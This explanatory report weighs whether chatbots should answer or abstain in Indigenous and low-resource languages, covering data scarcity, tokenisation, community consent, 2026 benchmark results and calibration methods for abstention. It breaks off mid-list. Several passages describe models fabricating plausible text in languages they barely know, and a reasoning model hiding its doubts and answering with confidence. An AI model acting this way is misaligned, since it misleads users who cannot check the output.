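# Should AI systems answer or abstain in Indigenous and low-resource languages?

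## What happens when someone writes to a chatbot in a language it barely knows?

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in writing or speech. Nearly every current chatbot uses a large language model, a statistical system trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text will continue. People can write to a chatbot in any language they can type, but for most of the world's approximately 7,000 languages, the model has had little or no text to learn from. Linguists, engineers and speakers of these languages disagree about what the chatbot should do in such cases and who should decide.

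When Kiado Cruz, a Zapotec communicator and researcher from Yagavila in southern Mexico, addressed an AI assistant in his language, it apologised for not understanding him. Arlette Xitlali Morales Diego reported the episode for the Mexican outlet *Animal Político* on 17 September 2026, according to AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026). Another assistant that works the same way might have answered Cruz with several confident sentences of something that looked like Zapotec.

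### How a model learns a language

During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next piece. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that came next slightly more probable. Repeating this over trillions of pieces produces a model that handles English word order or Spanish verb endings without anyone programming the rules. It picks them up from repetition, so it learns best the patterns that recur most. It may see a Zapotec verb form only twice, compared with millions of times for a common English construction.

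The amount of text available varies greatly between languages. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) notes that English is the first language of about 5% of the world's people but accounts for 44.9% of internet content and made up 93% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Developers have since used a broader mix of languages, but they can only add text that exists. Researchers call a language "low-resource" if it has little digital text or speech to train on, however many people speak it. Ximena Gutiérrez, a computational linguist at Mexico's national university, told *Animal Político* that systems struggle to learn what is scarce in their training data, and that computers alone cannot solve the problem.

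Some languages have little written text because a colonial language became the language of courts, schools and ministries, and people wrote their documents in that language instead of the ones they spoke at home. Others have no agreed spelling, several competing spellings, or no written form at all. A model trained only on text can learn nothing of an unwritten language, even one with a million speakers.

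The available text can also be lopsided. Greenlanders use their language for everything, including teenagers' text messages, but *Tokenization on Trial* (Ploeger, Saucedo and colleagues, 2025) took its matched Danish and Greenlandic sentences from Greenland's law collections, because numbered clauses make the two versions easy to align. This produced 41,936 matched lines. A large public collection of translated text had 291 for the same pair of languages, most of them a single word long. A translation program trained on the new set would learn from a large amount of legal text, with no examples of how people write text messages.

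### Cutting words into pieces

A separate program called the tokeniser cuts text into pieces called tokens, and the language model works only with these. One common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters, joins the pair that most often occurs side by side, and repeats this step until it has a vocabulary of the desired size. Frequent English words end up as single tokens, while rarer words are split into several.

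Greenlandic is difficult for this method because it is polysynthetic, meaning that a single word can express what English spreads over a clause. A long entry in one Greenlandic word list translates as "it can be expected to have been eating jellyfish". Each of those nine English words appears many times in the training data of an English-trained model. The Greenlandic form may not appear even once, so the model has to build its meaning from the parts, and it matters where the tokeniser splits the word. In English, for example, splitting "unhappiness" into un-happi-ness gives parts that carry their meaning over to other words, while splitting it into unh-app-iness gives parts that are close to useless.

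Ploeger and colleagues tested four methods of splitting Greenlandic words into tokens. One of them, byte-pair encoding, produced about 2.3 pieces per word on average. On 499 words and phrases whose divisions a native speaker had corrected, only about 11% of its pieces were real parts of words. The best method reached about 31%. These tokenisers were trained on Greenlandic text, so a commercial chatbot's tokeniser, built mostly from text in larger languages, would presumably do worse.

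Poor tokenisation probably aggravates a shortage of text more than it causes failure by itself. In the same experiments, byte-pair encoding was the worst at splitting words into their real parts but gave the best translations into Danish. Other methods did better for translation into Greenlandic. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) reports the broader finding stated in its title.

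### Why something always comes out

Splitting words into pieces lets a system represent almost any word, which matters more here than how well it splits them. When Ploeger and colleagues left Greenlandic words whole, 14.3% of the words in their test text were unknown to the system, which could only replace them with a blank marker. With byte-pair encoding, the unknown share fell to about 0.005%. This clearly helps translation, but it also removes a crude warning that a word is unfamiliar, because a system that can spell out any string of letters rarely meets a word it cannot represent. When generating text, it can also assemble pieces into words that no speaker has ever used.

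A language model can always produce more text, even in a language it barely knows. At each step it divides a total probability of one among all the pieces of text in its vocabulary, so some piece always ranks highest, however weak the grounds. The program picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats. A model needs relatively little text to learn typical letter sequences and common endings, but much more to learn correct grammar and meaning. Its output can therefore look right to an outsider long before a speaker would accept it. Presenting invented words, grammar, stories or customs as real is called fabrication.

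The same process produced the apology that Cruz received. After the first round of training, developers usually train a chatbot further on sample conversations, a step called fine-tuning, and it learns to apologise or decline in certain situations. "I'm sorry, I don't understand" then becomes a probable continuation when the input resembles messages that received an apology in those conversations, and a message in Zapotec may or may not resemble them.

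### Indigenous and low-resource are different things

Writers on language technology often use "Indigenous" and "low-resource" together, and many languages are both. But "low-resource" refers to the amount of data available in a language, while "Indigenous" refers to the status and rights of the people whose language it is.

Hausa, a West African language, has tens of millions of speakers but far less digital text than that number would suggest. A colonial border divided its speakers between Nigeria and Niger, where English and French became the languages of official life. But the Hausa are one of the largest populations in Nigeria, and few people would class them as an Indigenous people in the sense used in international rights law. Chatbots serve Hausa speakers poorly mostly because of a lack of data and investment.

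Greenlandic has roughly 57,000 speakers and a stronger political position than almost any other Indigenous language. It has been Greenland's sole official language since 2009, though Danish remains common in public administration and essential for higher education. People of all ages speak it, and a public language secretariat maintains a spell-checker and other tools. Speakers have asked for machine translation. Greenlandic is still low-resource, and its smaller dialects are even more so. Ploeger and colleagues knew of no published dataset for the eastern dialect or for the northern one, which has about 1,000 speakers.

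Ayapaneco is spoken in the village of Ayapa in the Mexican state of Tabasco. Past censuses counted between 21 and 71 speakers, and those who remain are mostly elderly. The web has no large body of Ayapaneco text, so any new material has to come from particular people whom everyone in the village can name. Taking a recording from them without asking is more personal than copying a Hausa news site. Smart and colleagues point out that people may hold strongly to a language that nobody speaks fluently any more, and some communities regard their language, including the uses others make of it, as something they own.

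So more data would do much to solve the Hausa problem, but for Ayapaneco, gathering data is part of what people dispute.

### What the system can do

Suppose a parent in Nuuk, Greenland's capital, asks a chatbot in Greenlandic how much fever medicine a small child can take. The chatbot has five broad options.

- It can attempt an answer in Greenlandic, without comment. If the Greenlandic is sound, the parent gets what a Danish-speaking parent would get. If it is not, nothing in the reply gives that away.
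- It can attempt an answer and attach a warning that the Greenlandic may contain errors. This helps only if the parent can check the answer elsewhere, and a warning on every reply soon becomes wallpaper.
- It can reply in a dominant language, here Danish or English. That serves a parent who reads Danish, provided the model understood the question. If it did not, the parent receives flawless Danish about something else.
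- It can answer in part: the dose in figures, the name of the medicine and a telephone number, with a plain statement that it has left out the rest.
- It can decline, as Cruz's assistant did, with or without a pointer to someone who can help.

Abstention means declining to answer, wholly or in part, instead of giving a best guess. The fourth and fifth options are full abstentions. In the third, the system declines to use the language but still answers the question. In the first two, the system may also use a translation relay, in which it translates the question into a major language, answers it there and translates the answer back. The parent sees Greenlandic whether or not the system does this.

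Every option except simply attempting an answer requires the system to detect that it handles the language badly, which is difficult. Language identification software assigns labels to text, but languages blend into their neighbours, vary in spelling and mix within a sentence, and some have no code in the international standard that the software relies on. Zapotec is a group of related languages, many not mutually intelligible, so even a system that correctly labelled Cruz's message "Zapotec" might have answered him in the wrong one.

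### Two reasons to decline

A system may abstain for lack of competence, because its answer is likely to be wrong. The case for this rests on error rates, which differ greatly between languages and tasks. A system may also abstain for lack of permission, because the people concerned have not agreed to the use, even if the answer would be right.

If a developer built a model that wrote Cruz's Zapotec faultlessly, the first reason would disappear. The second would remain and might well grow stronger, because the developer would have needed a great deal of Zapotec speech and writing, and people could ask how it obtained them. The computational linguist Manuel Mager Hois discussed this issue in a lecture at Mexico's National Institute of Anthropology and History, summarised in INAH's *En conferencia, debaten los retos de las lenguas indígenas* (2026). He said that digitising a language raises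 the questions of who produces and keeps the data, who has the right to use them, and whether communities can decide how technology uses their linguistic heritage. Several frameworks for Indigenous data governance are attempts to turn such questions into rules.

The two reasons also call for different evidence. Speakers can test a model's competence by reading its output, but no such test can show that their community consented. A community may also welcome a system that turns out to work badly. A user who is told only "I can't help in this language" can't tell which reason applies. If the problem is competence, the user might try a better system; if it is consent, they might want to know whose decision it was.

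### Questions in a language and questions about its people

Someone who asks in English about Zapotec weddings faces a different problem from Cruz's. The model's English is excellent and the tokeniser splits the words cleanly, so any weakness lies in the sources. *Indigenous digital activists in Mexico assert their self-determination* (Global Voices, 2025) reports on a forum where participants objected that the data behind AI come from outside perspectives that are biased, incomplete and out of date. One participant, Verónica Aguilar, said that AI systems make new content from existing material, and that much of this material is folklorising work promoted in the last century.

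Errors about Indigenous cultures are harder to catch when the conversation is in English. Someone who writes in Zapotec can usually tell when the reply is not Zapotec, but someone who asks in English about Zapotec customs is often an outsider who can't tell a real custom from a plausible invention. Fluent English also makes the answer seem more reliable than it is. A rule that made a chatbot cautious whenever it detected an Indigenous language would not apply to these questions. Permission can be an issue in any language, since some knowledge is not meant for outsiders.

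### The dispute

Indigenous speakers disagree about how much they want their languages included in AI systems, and on what terms. In September 2026, Moisés Hilario López, a Mixtec engineer, addressed Mexico's Congress in his language, tu'un savi, and proposed living digital archives and AI trained on elders' voices. The headline of the report by Saldaña and Méndez (2026), *They Want to Erase Us From the Digital Cloud*, reflects what he sees as the alternative. On that view, every refusal sends a speaker back to Spanish or English and confirms that the language has no place in modern life. Marco Martínez, an Ayuujk activist whom *Animal Político* also interviewed, argues that teaching a language to a machine does not revive it. He says planning and transmission between generations sustain a language, and he sees no point in its presence in the system "if the code does not belong to us". The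 Ayuujk linguist Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil goes further and asks whether AI is necessary at all, given the water, energy and minerals it consumes, though she would leave the answer to the communities. According to AIthropology Lab, she has also written that nobody would dispute the inclusion of Indigenous languages if digital technologies were collective goods with free and fair access. She therefore objects to the terms of inclusion, which a chatbot fluent in Ayuujk would not change.

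## How good are current models in these languages?

Most other arguments about whether a chatbot should answer depend on how well models perform, which varies with the language, the model and the task. A model may interpret a question in Hausa correctly but write poor Hausa, or translate a sentence about fertility rates but be unable to give Nigeria's rate. Researchers tested several of these abilities separately in 2026, and scores on one poorly predict scores on the others.

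### Recognising a language

Models score highest when they only have to recognise correct language or answer questions about it. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) tested 121 models on 135 questions about Kiswahili, which they built from Kenyan curriculum documents, teachers' guides and schoolbooks. One question is how many consonant sounds the letters d and h stand for in *fedha*, "money". In the November 2026 results, the leading models scored above 90%. The best model small enough to run on a phone or tablet, Qwen3.5 9B, got 91.7% on an English test made the same way but only 51.9% on the Kiswahili one. A school without a reliable internet connection would have to use a model of about that size. All the questions were in English, so the models didn't have to understand questions in Kiswahili, and Lelièvre and colleagues treat the scores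 as an upper bound.

*TatBLiMP* (2026) is a grammar test for Tatar, a Turkic language of Russia. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Google's Gemma-4-31B passed 92.4% of items, although Google does not list Tatar among the model's languages. Alibaba does list Tatar for Qwen3-32B, which passed 81.1% and did no better than chance on one type of construction. A developer's list of supported languages is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do. The test also does not require models to write Tatar, and people learning a second language find it much easier to recognize a correct sentence than to produce one.

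### Translation

Translation tests usually measure how much a machine's output overlaps with a human translation. The common measures, BLEU and chrF, run from 0 to 100. BLEU counts matching runs of one to four words, while chrF counts matching runs of characters, which works better for languages that build long words from many parts. By a rule of thumb in Google's documentation, a BLEU score below 10 means a translation is almost useless, scores in the 20s mean the gist is clear despite major grammatical errors, and translations become understandable at about 30.

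*Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) counted a translation as usable if it passed thresholds of 30 and, on a variant called chrF++, 45. The study, run in 2026, tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and several language models on 2,100 pandemic-related sentences in 36 languages. The language models included GPT-5.4 and two cheaper models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. All the systems did well in the major world and regional languages. In low-resource languages, Google usually scored highest, though GPT-5.4 was the best at translating into Kinyarwanda and Burmese.

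Nearly every system scored higher translating into English than out of it, and the gap was especially wide for low-resource languages. Claude and Gemini could translate from Tigrinya, a language spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, but not into it. A chatbot built on such a model might understand a question in Tigrinya but be unable to answer in it.

Systems consistently had trouble with Dinka, from South Sudan, and with Nigerian Fulfulde and Kanuri. Microsoft and Claude did not support these three languages, and Gemini could only translate out of them. Some systems scored below 5 BLEU when translating into languages such as Dinka. Bansal and colleagues read such scores from language models as a sign that the models were making text up.

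Scores can also go down. Microsoft's translations out of English were worse in almost every language in 2025 than in 2023. Most had improved again by 2026, but scores for Somali and Tagalog dropped sharply that year.

The 36 languages in that study were all of some interest to aid agencies. *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 43 languages of Ghana, 42 of which had never appeared in a major translation benchmark. Every model was given the same 200 Bible verses in each language, paired with English, and the run finished on 29 January 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, averaging 24.6 BLEU and 29.2 chrF across the 43 languages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22.5 and 27.3, and GPT-4.1 averaged 21.2 and 25.2. The best model with freely downloadable weights, Kimi K2, scored 16.5 BLEU, and the weakest model, Mistral 7B, scored 4.2. By Google's rule of thumb,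 even the top three models' scores mean that a typical reader would get the gist, but with serious errors.

Scores vary widely between languages. The mean of BLEU and chrF, averaged over all 19 models, was 25.7 for Siwu, 21.8 for Twi and 11.7 for Nkonya. No model scored both highly and evenly across the set, so a good average doesn't show that a model works well in any particular language. Siwu's lead over Twi is surprising, because Siwu has few speakers and Twi has far more text online. Moore and colleagues suspect that the quality of the Bible translations affected the scores, and they warn that some models may have seen the same verses in training. Someone asking about a clinic appointment also needs quite different vocabulary from that of Scripture. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

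AmericasNLP, a research workshop, runs language technology contests for Indigenous languages of the Americas. Between 2021 and 2023, the best chrF++ score in its contests for translation from Spanish rose from 28.3 to 36.2 in Aymara, from 33.6 to 40.4 in Guarani and from 34.3 to 39.5 in Quechua. Dhawan, Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing*, fine-tuned the translation model mBART and reached 44.0 in Guarani, but their scores of 30.8 in Aymara and 37.8 in Quechua were below the best of 2023. None of these scores reaches the 45 that Bansal and colleagues require.

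Dhawan and colleagues got a higher score for Guarani than for Quechua, even though they had only about 26,000 sentence pairs for Guarani and 154,000 for Quechua. They attribute Aymara's poor result partly to its long chains of suffixes, which a tokeniser can split in the wrong places, as it does in Greenlandic. These systems were built specifically for translation, and a large chatbot could do better or worse. The contest's 2026 task was closer to what a chatbot does, since it involved writing captions for cultural images in Indigenous languages (*Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning*, 2026).

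### Answering questions

A model that translates a question correctly may still lack the fact needed to answer it. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether models fail because they can give a fact in English but not in Yorùbá, or because they never learned it in any language. Native speakers wrote 100 questions on population and health statistics in four Nigerian languages and then translated them into English. The researchers asked the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The table gives the percentage of questions about Nigeria that six large models answered correctly.

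| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

With 100 questions per language, a difference of two or three points means little. The main result is the low scores in the English column. The three strongest models scored 66–79% on the same questions about Britain and America, so they could handle the type of question but lacked the Nigerian figures. A translation relay would not help, because the models lack the answers in English too. The figures are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mostly from running prose. Afolabi and colleagues suspect this is the cause and suggest having the system look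 the figures up.

The British and American questions better measure the effect of the language itself, because the models did well enough on them in English for a drop to show. Across all eight models in the study, including two small ones adapted to Nigerian languages, switching from English to Yorùbá lowered scores by an average of 22–24 points, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all of their accuracy on British and American questions asked in a Nigerian language, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third. For a Hausa or Yorùbá speaker, the choice of chatbot may matter more than whether chatbots "support" the language.

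These results support only limited conclusions. Most of the answers are numbers, which require little Yorùbá to write, and 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a single survey report. Claude Opus 5 graded all the answers, including its own, and no human checked the grades. The weakness also seems particular to statistics. When the researchers questioned Claude Opus 5 in English about all 54 African countries, it got 96% on culture and 98% on politics but 26% on statistics. The easy questions concerned prominent facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks, so the 96% on culture is weak evidence that the model knows local customs, such as how a particular village conducts weddings.

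A model can also answer incorrectly when it is given a passage that contains the answer. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) gave five models Wikipedia passages and questions about them, in a test called MultiWikiQHalluA. A separate program then flagged any words in the answers that the passage did not support. Researchers call such text a hallucination, a broader term than fabrication that covers any fluent departure from the source or the facts. The figures below are the share of answers with at least one flagged word.

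| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The results date from May 2026, but the models are small or mid-sized ones from 2025, so a leading chatbot would probably do better. The flagging program may also exaggerate the gap. It was trained on errors that GPT-5-mini had inserted into correct answers, and Thoresen and Smart think it raises more false alarms in lower-resource languages. They report its accuracy for Danish and German but not for Icelandic. Still, false alarms alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 19% in the largest model. Icelandic also has more support than most low-resource languages, including a state, a school system and a publishing industry.

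### Writing more than a sentence

Longer replies leave more room for error, even when they are well organised. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models as tutors for English speakers learning ten African languages, from Amharic to Zulu. GPT-5.2 scored the lessons on four criteria. Google's Gemma-2-2B averaged 65.9% for coherence and naturalness but only 42.7% for linguistic and cultural accuracy. A beginner given a well-organised, encouraging lesson would have no way of telling that its grammar was wrong.

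Further training improved the scores of two models. The researchers took 194,700 dictionary entries, had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn some of them into practice conversations, and fine-tuned the models on those conversations. Llama-3-8B's overall score rose from 58.5% to 69.9%, and Gemma-3-12B's from 59.9% to 65.9%. The figures are from April 2026, and both models are far smaller than the ones behind the main commercial chatbots.

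Stronger models have improved a lot at some kinds of writing. Many Indians type their languages in Latin letters. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) had four models rewrite 142 English exchanges in romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. Native speakers gave 72 of the replies marks out of 12. GPT-5.5 averaged 10.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 9.3. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B averaged 4.5, falling to 2.9 in Kannada, and it sometimes just returned the English. The researchers picked many of the 72 because they suspected problems, so the marks probably understate ordinary performance.

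A model can also write well in a language but answer few factual questions correctly in it. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model that Afolabi and colleagues tested, was trained on as much Igbo as Hausa or Yorùbá, and its developers' human evaluators rated its Igbo above its Yorùbá. It still answered only 6% of the Nigerian questions correctly in Igbo, compared with 8% in Yorùbá and 12% in Hausa.

### Which languages have become usable

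The strongest models of 2026 now look usable for short factual questions in Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, provided they can answer the same questions in English. The same is probably true of Kiswahili, though its best scores come from questions asked in English. GPT-5.5 looks usable for everyday writing in romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. A good model should recognise correct Tatar grammar, but that is weak evidence of how well it writes Tatar. Some models are good enough to use for reading Tigrinya but not for writing it.

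The models of 2025 were not yet dependable in the 43 Ghanaian languages. Models are not safe to use in Dinka, Nigerian Fulfulde or Kanuri for anything that matters. Guarani comes close to the usual threshold with a purpose-built translator, Quechua falls further short, and Aymara is well below it.

Speakers of Cree, Navajo, Nahuatl or Sámi can infer very little from any of these figures. Even tests that aim to be broad cover such languages thinly. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a vocabulary test with four tasks, includes five Salishan languages from the Pacific Northwest in one task and none in the other three. For the family that includes Greenlandic and Inuktitut, it has five languages in one task, two in another and none in the other two.

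### Why quality is hard to know

For many of these languages, few people can judge a model's output. Marivate (2026) argues in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* that developers can now build and extend models much faster than communities can supply people to check them. Judging a chatbot's reply takes literacy, a sense of what is natural and culturally apt, and often enough subject knowledge to spot a false claim. The few qualified people also get requests from other projects, frequently for little or no pay. By Marivate's count, benchmarks cover fewer than 80 of Africa's 2,144 languages and fewer than 25 of more than 1,000 Indigenous languages of the Americas. The review draws mostly on African experience, but the shortage looks worse elsewhere. Ayapaneco, for example, has only a few dozen elderly speakers, so a single evaluation would take up the time of much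 of the community.

The shortage also affects the studies. Sharma and colleagues had only one judge per language, so nobody could check whether a second speaker would have agreed. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), Chung and Freienthal had three native speakers rate 100 machine-written customer-service conversations in Estonian. The speakers' agreement was 0.39 for coherence and 0.32 for fluency, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

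Automatic measures such as BLEU and chrF don't need human judges, but they reward overlap with one reference translation, so an equally good sentence in different words scores lower. They can also make bad output look better than it is. In the Ghanaian test, Mistral 7B scored only 4.2 on BLEU but 19.9 on chrF. Moore and colleagues take gaps like this as a sign that models preserve the structure of words better than the words themselves. A simpler explanation is that any two texts in the same language share many short letter sequences, which chrF counts. The study also reports an accuracy percentage for each language, and on that measure Twi ranked first instead of Siwu.

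Newer measures compare meaning instead of spelling, but they can also misjudge quality. Sharma and colleagues used one that scores how close a romanised reply is in meaning to the English original. When Qwen returned the English unchanged instead of writing Telugu, it got a perfect 1.0, while its romanised Telugu averaged 0.67. The same measure put GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 only 0.004 apart, although speakers rated them 1.4 points apart out of 12.

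Many researchers therefore use another language model to grade the answers. *BYOL* (2026), a project that adapts models to languages including Māori and Chichewa, used GPT-5-chat to choose between pairs of answers. But such a judge learned the language from the same scarce text as the models it grades. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared models in Bashkir, another Turkic language of Russia. Model judges rated the language of a small GPT-2 model above that of YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, by 2.66 to 2.56 out of 5, while three native speakers rated YandexGPT well ahead, by 3.82 to 2.33.

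Model judges sometimes score too high and sometimes too low, so researchers can't correct the errors by lowering every score. In the African tutoring study, native speakers mostly gave higher marks than GPT-5.2 did. In the Indian study, a model judge gave one reply 10.4 out of 12 and the native speaker gave it 3. Chung and Freienthal report that a GPT-5-mini judge ranked six models consistently across Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian on grammar, but not on coherence. The coherence finding needs checking, because their published average scores put the six models in almost the same order in all three languages.

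Differences in spelling and dialect also make it harder to judge how good a model is. The Quechua texts that Dhawan and colleagues used often had stray spaces inside words, such as "ch aypiqa" for *chaypiqa*. The team removed these spaces from both the output and the human translations before scoring, because otherwise a model would have lost marks for spelling correctly. Where a language has several accepted spellings, a model that uses one will score lower against a reference that uses another. Conversely, different varieties can be mistaken for one language. When Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini for Kurmanji Kurdish, both produced Sorani, which differs in grammar and usually in script.

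The scoring rules also do little to reward abstention. The Nigerian test counted a refusal as a wrong answer, so guessing at an unknown fertility rate scored no worse than declining to answer. Bansal and colleagues counted a language as supported if a model rarely failed to produce a translation, and they treated a statement that it could not do the task as a failure. By this measure, GPT-5.4-mini supports all 36 languages, including Dinka. Their separate quality scores can show when the translations are worthless, but a buyer who looks only at the list of supported languages would prefer a system that makes up Dinka text to one that declines to translate.

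## Can a model tell when it is wrong in these languages?

A translation program that declined every request in Dinka would never invent Dinka text, but it would also refuse the few sentences it could handle. Abstaining for lack of competence helps people only if the system declines the questions it would get wrong, so it needs a signal that differs between its correct and incorrect answers. Researchers have looked for this signal in a model's stated confidence, the variation among its answers, its internal activity and its reviews of its own answers. Most of these signals are weaker outside English, and some nearly disappear.

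### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

A typical abstention system gives each answer a confidence score and shows the answer only if the score passes a threshold. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 60 and gets 15 of those wrong. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 60%. Its selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, is 15 out of 60, or 25%. A stricter threshold usually lowers both, and how strict it should be depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

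Neither figure covers the 40 questions that the model declined. Suppose it would have answered 30 of them incorrectly and 10 correctly. Then 30 of its abstentions were correct, and 10 were false abstentions that left the user without a correct answer. A model that declines nearly everything can have a very low selective risk, so a fair test also counts false abstentions.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are correct. To measure this, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

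To abstain well, a model needs confidence scores that separate its correct answers from its wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. AUROC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 100% means perfect separation and 50% is no better than chance.

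### Inflated confidence in one language

Suppose the developer of the model above set its threshold using English questions and then offers the model to Yorùbá speakers. The model gets more questions wrong in Yorùbá, but its confidence scores stay high. It now answers 80 out of 100 questions, and 40 of those 80 answers are wrong, so coverage has risen to 80% and selective risk has doubled to 50%. If the developer monitors only coverage, the model will appear to serve Yorùbá speakers better than English speakers.

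Those numbers are invented, but *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured a milder version of the same problem. It tested 25 "decision models", which give a probability to each of several options so that other software can act on it, for example by blocking a harmful message. Across 13 languages, accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. For each model, the paper found the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of accepted answers were correct in English. With the same thresholds in Tamil, only 90% of accepted answers were correct, so selective risk doubled from 5% to 10%, even though coverage fell from 85% to 80%.

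A developer can set a separate threshold for each language, but this requires questions with known answers in that language. With 50 questions per language, accuracy on accepted answers recovered to 93.7% on average, and with 500 it reached 94.9%. Restoring accuracy also means answering fewer questions. At 95% accuracy, the models could answer only 60% of the questions in Tamil, compared with 85% in English, because their confidence scores were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in Tamil (an AUROC of 85.3, against 89.5 in English). Tamil has tens of millions of speakers who could write and check 500 questions, but this would be much harder in Ayapaneco, which has only a few dozen speakers.

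Some of the inflated confidence comes from fine-tuning. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on sets of instructions and sample answers in high-resource languages, then tested them on multiple-choice questions in up to 42 languages. One of these sets raised the average accuracy of Google's Gemma2-2B from 32.6% to 37.2%, but it also raised the model's calibration error from about 5 points to 32. In Yorùbá, which was absent from the fine-tuning data, confidence rose without any gain in accuracy.

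Label smoothing removed most of the damage. It trains the model to give the right answer slightly less than full probability and to spread the rest over the other options. Gemma's calibration error fell to about 4 points with almost no loss of accuracy, and the method required no Yorùbá data. It takes little effort, so developers have little reason not to try it. But lowering confidence across the board does not show which answers are wrong.

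### Asking the model

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Feng, Shi and colleagues tried this with Aya-13B, a multilingual model, in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024). They counted a decision as correct if the model answered a question it got right or abstained from one it got wrong. On encyclopaedic questions, 61.3% of its decisions were correct in high-resource languages and 48.6% in low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages, it gave the same score, such as 0.8, for almost every question, so any threshold would make the system answer almost everything or almost nothing.

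Aya-13B is an old model, but stated confidence is still a problem. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that the confidence that models express in words persistently differs from the probabilities they compute.

Newer "reasoning" models write out their working before they answer, and this working can contain doubts that the user never sees. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, give an example from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In a question written in Swahili, a family adopts seven kittens, then one of its cats has three times that many and another has 12, for a total of 40. The model's working included several readings of a phrase that means "heading home" and suggested that the seven animals might be adult cats. Its final reply tripled the 12 instead of the seven, set out the sum neatly and answered 55,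 with no hint of doubt. When any of the four open models Kang and Kim examined misunderstood a question, it often expressed uncertainty in its working but still gave a confident answer.

By default, commercial chatbots rarely decline to answer because of the language. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, counted outright refusals among 400 open-ended replies per language from each of four models. GPT-4o declined 1.5% of the questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. GPT-5.4, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash declined none in either language. But across ten models, a model judge flagged major fluency problems in 53% of the Zulu replies and the wrong language or a mixture of languages in 31%.

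These two sets of figures come from different groups of models, so they don't show that the same models wrote bad Zulu and failed to refuse. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about as well in the lower-resource languages as in the others, so they had little reason to refuse. The weaker open models had much more reason to, but *HealMed* did not count their refusals.

### Comparing several answers

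Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words. If the model has learned a fact well, its answers should agree, while invented answers should vary. SelfCheckGPT checks how well one answer matches the wording of the others. Another method, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

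Both methods miss an error that the model makes every time. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, notes that agreement checks fail when a model is overconfident about a false fact. Scarce training data could make this worse. If a model learns a misspelt or misused word from the few texts available, it may repeat that word in every answer, and the answers will agree perfectly. Sorting answers by meaning also requires a separate program that represents sentence meanings as numbers, and according to the survey, such programs are less robust in low-resource languages.

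The Multilingual Knowledge Abstention pipeline looks for agreement across languages instead. Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, describes these steps:

1. Translate a multiple-choice question and its options into six other languages.
2. Put each translation to the model.
3. Translate the answers back into the original language.
4. Choose the answer that is most similar, on average, to all the others.
5. Calculate a confidence score from how closely the other answers match it, giving extra weight to near-identical ones.
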